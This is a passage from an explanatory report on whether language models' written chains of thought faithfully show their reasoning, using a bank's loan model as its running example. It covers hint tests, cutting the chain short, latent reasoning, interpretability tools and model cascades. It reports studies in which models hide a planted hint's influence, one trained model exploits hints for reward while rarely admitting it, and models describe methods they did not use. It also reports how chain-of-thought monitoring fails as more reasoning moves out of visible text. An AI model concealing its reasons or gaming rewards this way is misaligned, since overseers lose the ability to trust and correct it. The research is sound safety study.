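- *Completeness*: the chain includes every factor that was critical to the answer.
- *Soundness*: the steps meet the usual standards of good reasoning, such as logic or the law.

A chain of reasoning can be faithful without being sound, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. If a model refuses a loan because it misread 0.45 as 0.54, a chain that contains the misreading is faithful. A faithful chain has to identify the factors that mattered most and describe correctly how they led to the decision, but it doesn't have to describe every calculation inside the network.

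Models can fail to show how they reached an answer, even on simple sums. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used a rough lookup of "something near 36 plus something near 60" alongside a more exact calculation. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described a sound method, adding the digits and carrying the one, but left out the lookup.

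Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe the problem as one of routes. Information in the prompt can reach the answer through the chain (prompt → chain → answer) or by a shortcut (prompt → answer). They define three properties of a faithful chain, where P is the prompt, C the chain and A the answer:

- It is *sufficient* if H(A | C) is low, meaning that somebody who saw only the chain would have little doubt about the answer.
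- It is *complete* if I(P; A | C) is close to zero, meaning that the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the chain is known.
- It is *necessary* if changing the chain changes the answer.

A chain can have some of these properties without the others. For example, "The debt ratio is too high, so refuse" is sufficient, but the model might have refused without writing it.

The two definitions of completeness can also conflict. Suppose the model tends to write about the applicant's debts when given one postcode and about the applicant's steady income when given another. Each answer follows from its chain, and the postcode has no further effect. The chain is complete by Jia and colleagues' definition, because all the relevant information passed through it, but incomplete by Barez and colleagues', because a reader would not learn from it that the postcode mattered.

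### Planting a hint

Researchers rarely know which factors influenced a model, so they often plant one. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the chain acknowledges the hint in those cases.

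In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues published the first well-known test of whether a model's written steps show how it reached its answer. In one experiment, they gave the models a prompt with solved multiple-choice examples in which the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written steps never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

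*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay on this literature, explains that the experiment tests whether the question affects the answer only through the chain. If the answers change while the chains stay roughly the same, the planted feature must have affected the answers by another route. In practice the chains often change too, because the model argues for a different option. The experiment is therefore better at showing that the chain leaves out the planted feature than at showing that the feature's influence bypassed the chain.

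Those models wrote steps only because the prompt asked for them. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. But when Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) planted six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. They also trained a model in a setting where it could earn rewards by exploiting hints. It learned to exploit them but mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of its chains of thought.

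Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. Text hints changed the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 runs, and the chain acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge may have used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

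The choice of judge made a large difference within Young's study too:

| Planted hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
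| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword method counted any chain with a phrase such as "the professor said", while Sonnet judged whether the chain relied on the hint. A chain that reads "the professor thinks it is C, but I will work it out myself" and then arrives at C counts under the keyword method but probably not under Sonnet's. Nearly all the chains mentioned the professor, so the dispute is mostly about whether those mentions amount to admitting the professor's influence.

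People who see only the final answer learn much less. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but they had to select exactly one option, and a short answer leaves little room for reasons. Either way, a bank that keeps only the answer will usually lose the evidence.

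A chain of thought that leaves out a hint may still be accurate in what it does include. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes part of the unfaithfulness reported in hint tests to incompleteness. For example, a model could have weighed the debt ratio exactly as it wrote and left out only the postcode. A safety researcher might consider that omission minor, even if the postcode was the fact that mattered most to the applicant.

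### Cutting the chain short or changing it

Hint experiments look for what a chain leaves out, but researchers can also alter the chain to test whether the model uses what it contains. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues took chains that a 175-billion-parameter model had written for eight multiple-choice tests. They cut each chain off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and made the model answer from each shortened version. If the model gave the same answer after the first sentence as after the full chain, the later sentences had probably not produced it.

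In a second test, another model introduced a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. One question said that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owned at least four. Changing 24% to 20% in the written steps led the model to calculate 6%. That wasn't one of the options, and the model chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%, so in this case it clearly relied on the written steps.

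| Test | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Answers changed by cutting the chain, averaged over cut points | Answers changed by adding a mistake, averaged over positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

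On easy science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer even when its written steps were changed. On algebra questions, its answer often depended on the steps. This dependence did not always make the model much more accurate. On LogiQA, the steps changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

On seven of the eight tests, writing a chain changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's, probably because the larger model could more often answer without one. Lanham and colleagues concluded that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

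These tests measure how much the answer depends on the chain, which is only one part of faithfulness. A model can depend heavily on a chain that leaves out something that influenced the answer, such as the postcode. It can also ignore a chain that correctly describes its internal calculation, as a person might work out 7 × 8 in their head and then write down the steps they used. Lanham and colleagues could not independently observe the model's internal process, so they could rule out particular kinds of unfaithfulness but could not show that a chain was faithful.

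Sometimes a reader can see from the text alone that the model did not follow its own steps. Barez and colleagues describe a chain that wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13", which is correct, without explaining the change. Someone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted whole sentences into the chains of three reasoning models. They asked the models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Albert Einstein. They then began the model's chain with a sentence such as "I should avoid Einstein", followed by a reason. Some reasons were plausible, for instance that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others were extreme,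 such as a hatred of humans.

| Model | Lists that still included the expected item (plausible / extreme reason) | Later explanations that gave the inserted reason (plausible / extreme) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% / 26.4% | 35.3% / 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% / 8.1% | 70.9% / 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% / 7.8% | 14.2% / 1.0% |

Without the inserted sentence, the expected item appeared in more than 99% of lists, so the text in the chain affected the answer. When Hao and colleagues asked the models why they had left the item out, most gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting a diverse range of fields.

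The second result concerns what models report when asked later; the chain itself did contain the real reason. The low rates for extreme reasons are also partly due to the definition of disclosure, which required a reply to present the inserted reason as the model's own. A reply that mentioned the hatred of humans but said the model would never think that way would not have counted. Still, the bank should keep the original chain and not rely on asking the model for an explanation afterwards.

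Tests of whether a model discloses what influenced its answer can rank models differently from tests of whether the answer depends on the written steps. Jia and colleagues compared two models on graduate-level science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. But when they prevented each model from using its chain of thought while answering, Qwen3-8B's answer probabilities changed less than DeepSeek's. Jia and colleagues treat this as a fault in the measure, since other measures ranked the models as expected. Alternatively, Qwen3-8B may have disclosed more while depending less on its chain of thought.

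### Changing the postcode

A bank can test its own model's stated reasons by changing details of an application and running the model again. If the chain gives the debt ratio as the reason for a refusal, the model should approve the same application with a much lower debt ratio and still refuse it with a different postcode. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat faithful self-description as this kind of consistency between what a model writes about itself and what it does with related inputs.

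One changed answer proves little, because the model may draw a different chain each time. If it refuses a file in 70% of runs, two runs of the same file will produce a refusal followed by an approval 21% of the time. So suppose the bank runs each version 100 times:

| Version of the file | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 70 |
| Only the postcode changed | 20 |
| Only the debt ratio changed, from 0.45 to 0.30 | 40 |

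Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use a formula from epidemiology to estimate how many of the original refusals the postcode influenced. If a different postcode still leads to refusal 20% of the time, they assume that the other factors and chance could account for at most that many of the original refusals. The postcode then influenced at least

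(0.70 − 0.20) / 0.70 ≈ 0.71

of them, or 50 out of 70. If only two of the 70 chains mention the postcode as a reason, the model discloses its influence far too rarely.

By the same calculation, the debt ratio also influenced at least 30 of the 70 refusals, so at least ten depended on both facts. The chains were therefore incomplete, but the debt ratio given in them was a real reason for some of the refusals.

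The experiment does not show whether the postcode acted through a shortcut or by changing what the model wrote. To find out, the bank could keep one finished chain, change the postcode in the file, and recalculate the probability of refusal. If the probability hardly changes, the postcode works mainly through the content of the chain. The experiment also does not show what the model associates with the postcode, which might be local house prices or the ethnicity of residents. It is not evidence of deliberate concealment either.

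The comparison also cannot show whether the postcode caused this applicant's refusal. Twenty of the 100 runs would have ended in refusal with the other postcode too, and the applicant's refusal could be one of them. Bürger and colleagues likewise claim only that their experiments measure how often a factor influences a model's answers, not whether it influenced a particular one. The bank can conclude that its model is unfit to decide such cases, but it cannot tell the applicant for certain that the postcode was the reason.

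### When the answer is fixed before the chain ends

A different kind of test examines the network's internal values while it writes. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the *logit lens*. At the end of each step, they passed the internal values through the final calculation that normally produces the next token, which gave them the probability of the correct answer. If it was above 0.3, they counted the model as committed to that answer. They then checked whether the written text had reached the answer yet.

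Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the model's written text and internal state agreed on only 61.9% of steps. Agreement varied more by task than by model. Llama 3.1 8B's text and internal state agreed on 91% of steps on a set of logic problems, while Qwen2.5-32B's agreed on 4% on ProsQA, a planning task.

The most common type of mismatch, 58% of the total, occurred at steps where the internal probability hardly changed. Li and colleagues interpret most of these steps as text the model wrote after it had settled on an answer. To test this, they replaced the text at such steps with other text. Accuracy stayed the same, whereas replacing neighbouring steps lowered it. Cutting a chain at one of these steps also gave an accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. This is weaker evidence, because steps written after the model has settled on an answer tend to come late in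 the chain, where a cut lowers accuracy less.

The 61.9% figure does not measure the share of honest steps, because a model that settles on the right answer at step two and then explains it for eight more steps counts as mismatched throughout, even if the explanation is accurate. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so it can miss a model's early commitment to a wrong one. The result does show that the order of the text is a poor guide to when the model decided. For example, the loan model could have settled on refusal while still writing that it would weigh the applicant's income against the debts.

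### Which steps mattered

Even when a chain affects the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which part was responsible. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* measured the importance of each step in chains written for mathematics problems. The researchers stopped the chain at each step and had the model finish it 50 times. They defined a step's importance as the change it made in how often the model reached its original final answer.

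In one long chain, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, and the two sentences look equally important on the page. After the first, it checked the set-up of the problem, and the probability of its final answer did not change. After the second, it questioned the coordinates of one point and found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

Such turning points were rare. In the smallest model, with reasoning switched off, only 1.8% of steps changed the probability by more than ten points. The researchers asked other language models to find these steps from the text. The best one reached about a ninth of the maximum score that the measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when it was right. This may be because an obvious mistake is easier to spot than the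 step that made a solution work.

The same method can show that a model's acknowledgment of a hint had no measurable effect on its answer, which ordinary hint tests miss. The researchers gave a small reasoning model 100 stories and asked whether the author had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely verdict. When the prompt suggested a verdict, only 15% did. In most responses to prompts with a hint, the verdict was already nearly certain, so even a sentence that openly acknowledged the suggestion had no measurable effect.

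A step that scores zero may still be necessary. If a model always works out part of a logical expression correctly, writing that part down does not change the probability of the final answer, even though the model may need the result later. The measure identifies the points where the outcome was still open, which is useful for finding out why one run ended in refusal and another in approval.

### When the model needs the chain

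Many of these failures occur on questions that a model can answer without writing anything, and Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why they occur. The chain can then be a justification added after the network has worked out the answer internally. When a task is too hard for a single pass, the model has to write its intermediate results in the text, where people can read them. In the team's experiments on such tasks, readers of the chain could detect what the model was doing almost perfectly.

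The evaluation group METR takes a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It accepts that nobody should take everything in a chain at face value, but considers complete faithfulness a very strict standard that most safety work may not need. METR compares the chain to a scratchpad that a model uses for planning and memory, rather than a description of itself. A developer checking whether a model is planning sabotage needs the chain to reveal the plan, but doesn't need it to record every influence on the model.

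Several of the results above fit this argument. Lanham and colleagues' model relied on its chains most for algebra, which it did badly without them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that responses to harder mathematics problems were more likely to contain a step that changed the outcome. But in Li and colleagues' data, the text and the internal state tended to agree least on the tasks where chains raised accuracy most, though one planning task accounts for much of that correlation.

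Bürger and colleagues tested the argument directly. They chose tasks so hard that the model gave the target answer less than 1% of the time without a chain, so the chain could not have been a justification for an answer it already had. In a medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a chain, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never mentioned either influence.

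The explanation is that a model can need the chain for one part of a task and not for another. Bürger and colleagues distinguish four levels:

- *Level 0*: the model may be able to answer without the chain.
- *Level 1*: it needs the chain to answer, but a particular factor can still affect the answer separately. For example, the model might write out the conversion of laboratory values and then take the patient's age into account in a single pass.
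- *Level 2*: the factor acts only through the chain, for instance by slightly biasing many of its steps.
- *Level 3*: the model has to devote several passes in a row to the factor itself.

They found failures at the first three levels in models from two families. They expect chains to become informative at the fourth if the number of passes is large enough, and think Emmons and colleagues' experiments were probably of that kind. The result depends on the assumption that a factor is important enough to mention if it changes the rate of an answer by more than eight percentage points. This is debatable, since a doctor might take a patient's sex into account without writing it down.

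In the loan example, taking the note about the bank's error into account involves several steps, so if the model needs to write them down, they will probably show whether it used the note. A prejudice against a postcode requires no intermediate steps, so it can change the decision in a single pass, however long the chain is. The necessity argument therefore gives much more reason to expect written steps to reveal elaborate plans than to reveal discrimination. It also depends on the model writing its intermediate results as readable text, which it does not always have to do.

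Training might force a model to use its chain of thought when the task does not. Jia and colleagues changed the training algorithm so that it no longer reinforced direct connections from the prompt to the answer. In their experiments, this made the chain more likely to show that the model was following a hint or cheating on a coding test.

### "Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability"

Barez and colleagues conclude from such evidence that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy explanation. They mainly criticize how other researchers use chains. They collected 1,000 recent papers on the technique and had GPT-4o classify the claims in them. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or the argument for its safety depended on the chain showing how the model actually reasoned. The share was 14 of 35 for medical papers and 14 of 37 for papers on autonomous systems. The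 figures are rough because these two groups are small and a language model classified the claims.

They ask researchers to verify a chain before treating it as an explanation and to report the results of that check. They still want people to read chains, which they consider useful for communication and monitoring. In practice, they and METR agree on more than their titles suggest, since both warn against taking chains at face value and both would keep using them.

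How much an omission matters is still disputed, and it depends on who is reading. A chain that reveals most dangerous plans is useful to a safety team, even if it omits many smaller influences. But a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank refused them needs the decisive factor in their own case. If that factor was their postcode and the chain omits it, the chain doesn't explain the refusal and may also persuade them that the decision was fair.

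### A model's reasons and a person's reasons

Companies and researchers also use language models to predict what people will decide. A chain may then explain how the model reached its prediction without explaining why the person made the decision. Suppose a bank trains a model to predict an experienced loan officer's decisions, and the model writes that the officer will refuse an application because of the debt ratio. Even if the debt ratio did lead the model to its prediction, the officer may have refused because of the applicant's job.

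Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, separates three achievements that people often confuse: predicting a decision, producing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it by identifying what actually caused or shaped it. Each needs its own evidence. Accurate predictions show that a model has captured patterns in people's choices, but many different mechanisms could produce the same patterns. A convincing rationale shows only that the model can write one. Garnelo and Czarnecki's language model, for example, stated rules that its own predictions did not follow.

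Asking the officer would not settle the matter either, because people often lack access to the causes of their own judgements. Wang cites experiments in which participants gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly switched.

Wang therefore asks anyone who claims to explain a decision to state exactly what they are explaining, such as which facts the officer looked at or how strongly the officer disliked losses. They should then choose a test that fits that claim. To test a claim about attention, they could track the officer's eyes or hide part of the file. To test a claim about dislike of losses, they could present the same loan once as a possible gain and once as a possible loss.

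They also need to rule out a simpler system that predicts the decision first and makes up the reasons afterwards. The bank could ask a second model, which had no part in the prediction, to write reasons for the predicted refusals. If officers find those reasons just as convincing, their approval of the first model's reasons is not evidence that the first model has explained its decisions.

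## Reasoning that is never written down

A language model that returns only an answer or a probability may still have carried out intermediate steps. Each layer of a transformer outputs its results as *activations*, often several thousand numbers for each token, which later layers can use in their own computations.

With the loan file, for instance, early layers could combine the words of the note into activations that represent a mistake by the bank. Middle layers could use these to discount the missed payment, and later layers could turn the remaining evidence into a probability of default. Each step depends on the one before, and none produces text. Researchers have found look-ahead inside a chess network, which shows that networks can learn to calculate this way.

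Even a model that writes a long chain of thought leaves most of its calculation out of the text. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token it writes can carry at most about 17 bits of information. A list of 4,096 activations inside the model, at 16 bits each, can hold up to 65,536 bits.

### How hard a problem models can solve without writing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) summarises *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). The researchers had models answer maths problems without written working. They measured each problem's difficulty by the estimated time a strong maths competition student would need to solve it.

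On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). The models that AISI had tested before Astra could solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes at most.

A model gets some hard problems right and some easy ones wrong, so researchers need a rule for turning its results into a single time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) uses a common one. It fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the time people need, and reports the time at which the curve crosses 50%. For Astra, the fitted curve is roughly

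log-odds of success = 0.55 × ln(18.7 / t),

where t is the time a person needs, in minutes. The log-odds are zero at 18.7 minutes, so Astra should solve half the problems of that length. It should solve about 34% of one-hour problems. To solve 80%, it would have to stick to problems that take a person about a minute and a half, which may matter more to a bank than the headline figure.

The 18.7 minutes is a rough estimate. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the study's 37 tests, so too few problems were hard enough to show where its success rate falls to half. The original fit gave 2.5 hours, with practically no upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary tests of problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. When they instead dropped the tests that Astra had nearly mastered, they got 9.2 minutes. They think the true figure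 is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with 3.0 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. In a previous study with data up to April 2026, they predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

The improvement varied greatly between tasks:

| Task, answered without written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
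| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The lookup task gives the clearest evidence that the model holds intermediate results in its activations. Each lookup depends on the result of the previous one, and Astra followed chains of up to ten links without an error. Its success rate fell to 50% on KenKen puzzles that take people about 15 seconds, whereas in competition maths it fell to 50% on problems that take people about 24 minutes. A model's result in maths is therefore a poor guide to how well it would weigh a loan file without writing out its reasoning. Some of the gain over GPT-5.5 could come from a new prompt that instructed Astra to give its answer as the first token, although the researchers doubt that this matters.

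Meaningless text can help too. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each maths question, Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. The network calculates activations for every added token, which probably lets it do more work on the problem in parallel, even though the numbers add no information about the problem and the network has no more layers than before. However, rows of dots hardly helped in the 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues, and counting to ten lowered Astra's score on a numerical test of strategic scheming by 14 points.

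### The link with pretraining

Developers call the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, *pretraining* and its product the *base model*. The usual measure of success is *perplexity*:

perplexity = e^(average log loss per token).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. If it raises that probability to 0.5, its perplexity falls to 2.

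Text often contains a result without the working behind it. After "36 + 59 =", the next token is usually "95", and a model can predict this reliably only if it has memorised the sum or can calculate it in its activations. Pretraining therefore directly rewards calculation that is never written down.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied this link in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*. They found that lower perplexity in the base model and some changes to the network's design improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. The team calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

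draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks all the leading companies to publish their own figures. A correlation across models cannot show that perplexity is itself the cause, because a base model with lower perplexity often also has more parameters or better training data. For someone who relies on reading chains, the distinction makes little practical difference, since companies pursue all of these improvements together.

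The trend weakens Emmons and colleagues' argument that a model has to write down its intermediate results when a task is too hard for a single pass. As models get better at unwritten reasoning, fewer tasks are that hard. A company that showed last year that its model needed written reasoning for some task would have to repeat the test on this year's model.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, including OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that people's ability to monitor chains of thought "may be fragile" and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. In September 2026, Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text.

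### Networks designed to reason internally

The number of layers limits how many sequential steps an ordinary transformer can do before it has to write a token. Some researchers have removed this limit by letting the network keep computing without writing tokens.

A model can reason without writing out its steps if its activations are fed back in as input. In Coconut, a design introduced by Shibo Hao and colleagues at the end of 2024, the vector of final activations from one pass becomes the input to the next, and the model picks no token in between. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, on written solutions and gradually replaced the written steps with these vectors. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the model solved 34.1% using vectors, compared with 16.5% when it answered directly and 42.9% when it wrote out its steps. On ProsQA, where it had to find a path through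 a network of linked statements, it scored 97.0% with vectors and 77.5% with written steps. Vectors probably worked better on this task because each one can represent several possible paths at once, while a written step commits the model to one.

The other way is to repeat layers. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model with 3.5 billion parameters that passes its input through two layers, then repeatedly through a block of four, and finally through two more. The user chooses the number of repetitions. With 32, the input goes through 132 layers, though the model stores parameters for only eight. Performance on easy tasks stopped improving after a few repetitions, while maths problems benefited from more. Later in 2025, Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues reported that their repeated-layer models, with up to 2.6 billion parameters, matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion on many benchmarks.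 Their experiments suggest that repetition makes a model better at combining facts but does not let it store more of them.

This design may already be in wide use. As draganover notes, the news site The Information has reported that GPT-6 Astra is a *looped transformer*, a network that repeats its layers.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) uses the term *latent reasoning* for complex reasoning that does not appear in the chain of thought. The organisation, which studies AI safety, wants companies to report how much of it their designs allow. Its preferred measure, *opaque serial depth*, comes from Google DeepMind. It is roughly the longest run of dependent calculations that a model can make before it has to produce something readable. If each layer counts as one calculation, a network with 60 layers compares as follows:

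| Design | Longest unreadable run |
|---|---|
| Writes a token after every pass | 60 |
| Repeats all its layers four times before each token | 240 |
| Feeds back ten internal vectors before writing a token | 660 |

The measure gives an upper limit. A network with a depth of 660 could do nothing useful with most of that depth, so researchers still have to test what the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

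### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers have developed several tools for examining the calculations themselves. Addition is a good test case because people know what the right steps are. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes more fully the sum mentioned earlier, which Lindsey and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The model works along two routes in parallel. One roughly estimates the size of the answer, and the other uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. Neither is enough alone, but together they give the answer. If the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. The model never has to carry a one from the units to the tens.

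To look for the last-digit route, researchers could record the activations for thousands of sums and fit a *probe*, like the one for the chess network, to predict the last digit of each answer. If the probe works on new sums, the activations contain that information. But a probe for "a one was carried" would probably work too, because a one is carried whenever the two last digits add up to ten or more. That result would seem to confirm the schoolbook method even though the model does not use it.

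An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers could replace the activations that represent "ends in 5" with those from a sum that ends in 4. If the model then answers 94 instead of 95, those activations help determine the last digit. The result would also suggest that the estimate of the size comes from elsewhere, since the answer stays in the nineties.

Researchers can use an *attribution graph* to find possible places to intervene. Lindsey and colleagues trained a *replacement model* to imitate much of the original network's calculation with units called *features*. These are easier to interpret than the network's own units, its *neurons*, many of which respond to several unrelated concepts. A feature might respond to numbers near 36, for example, or to the addition of a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9. For a single prompt, the researchers calculated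 how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, then removed the weak connections to leave a diagram of the two routes. SHAP divides credit among a model's inputs, whereas an attribution graph also assigns it to the steps between input and answer. The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by intervening on the original.

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1, which is not the method in the graph. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to learn for itself how to add within its activations. If so, its account was false because it has no reliable access to how it adds, not because it was lying, and asking it to be more honest would not correct the error.

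### Explaining one refusal

Suppose the bank wants to know whether the applicant's postcode caused a particular refusal. A probe will almost certainly find the postcode in the activations because it was in the file, so finding it there is no evidence that the model used it.

The bank could remove the activations that represent the postcode and find that the probability of refusal falls from 0.70 to 0.30. This would be much better evidence that the postcode influenced the decision, but the same activations might carry information about local house prices, which the bank may regard as a legitimate factor. Removing them can also put the network into a state that no real application would produce, and its behaviour there may be misleading. If the probability did not change, the postcode could still have influenced the decision through activations that the bank had missed.

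An attribution graph would show more of the route, but it would leave gaps that matter here. Lindsey and colleagues' method takes as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, and whether the model connected the note about the bank's error with the missed payment may depend on that. They also found that their graphs gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's calculation even on short, simple prompts, and that people need a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

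Each graph also explains only one token. If the model wrote a 500-token chain of thought before refusing, a complete analysis would need 500 graphs. At two hours each, that would take 1,000 hours for one applicant. The bank could save time by studying only the decisive tokens, but readers are bad at identifying them from the text.

The bank may not be able to use these tools at all, because they require access to the network's activations. It would have that access with an open-weight model such as Clef or Kev, but with Jev or GPT-6 Astra it can see only what the company's service returns.

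## Combining fast predictions with explicit reasoning

A bank can send every loan file to a fast predictor, accept the answer when the predictor is confident, and pass the other files to a slower model that reasons, or to an employee. Passing a case on in this way is called *escalation*, and the whole arrangement is a *cascade*. Its average cost per case is

fast cost + share escalated × slow cost.

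As noted earlier, Jev costs $0.05 per 1,000 requests and Claude Opus 5.5 costs $10.38. Running Jev on every request and escalating 17% of them to Opus would cost 0.05 + 0.17 × 10.38 = $1.81 per 1,000, less than a fifth of the price of sending everything to Opus.

The cascade gives the slow model's answer on every escalated case, so its accuracy can differ from the slow model's only because of the cases the fast model keeps:

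cascade accuracy − slow accuracy = share kept × (fast accuracy − slow accuracy on the kept cases).

A fast model that is much worse overall can still be a good first stage if it passes the cases it would get wrong to the next stage.

The bank should escalate files whose predicted default probability is close to its cut-off of 0.167, even though predictions near 0.50 are the least certain. A prediction of 0.17 looks fairly confident because it implies a 0.83 probability of repayment, but a tiny error would reverse the decision. With a prediction of 0.50, the bank would refuse the loan even if the true probability were 0.30.

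### Escalation in tests of AI judges

Two studies tested escalation on a different task, in which a language model acts as a judge and decides, for example, which of two chatbot answers is better. Developers often use models this way and may need many thousands of verdicts.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compares Jev with 16 other judges. On RewardBench, a benchmark of mostly ordinary preferences, Jev and GPT-6 Astra both agreed with the labels on 92.5% of pairs. On JudgeBench, where the judge often has to work out which answer is correct, Jev scored 78.6% and GPT-6 scored 93.1%. Jev did about as well as GPT-6 when the text alone was enough to reach a verdict, and fell furthest behind on logic puzzles, where it scored 68.4% against 95.9%.

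The researchers then built a cascade. Jev judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its probabilities. If the higher average reached a threshold, they accepted Jev's verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 judged the pair without seeing Jev's answer. For the first two rows below, they set the threshold at 0.90 using 96 other pairs. For the last two, they ran the cascade live on new material, with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99.

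| Test pairs | Jev alone | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Escalated | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE, mostly maths, science and code (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench with answers from another model (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

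The cascade beat GPT-6 on RewardBench because the two models made different mistakes. On the harder tests, it matched or nearly matched GPT-6's accuracy but saved much less. In the live test, it saved almost no time, with a median of 1.87 seconds per pair against 1.91, because most pairs went through both models.

Choosing the threshold from a small sample is risky. On 100 PPE pairs set aside for this purpose, a threshold of 0.90 gave two fewer right answers than GPT-6 alone, which was just within the researchers' tolerance of two percentage points. But a loss measured on 100 pairs is imprecise. They therefore calculated a pessimistic estimate, the measured difference minus 1.645 standard errors:

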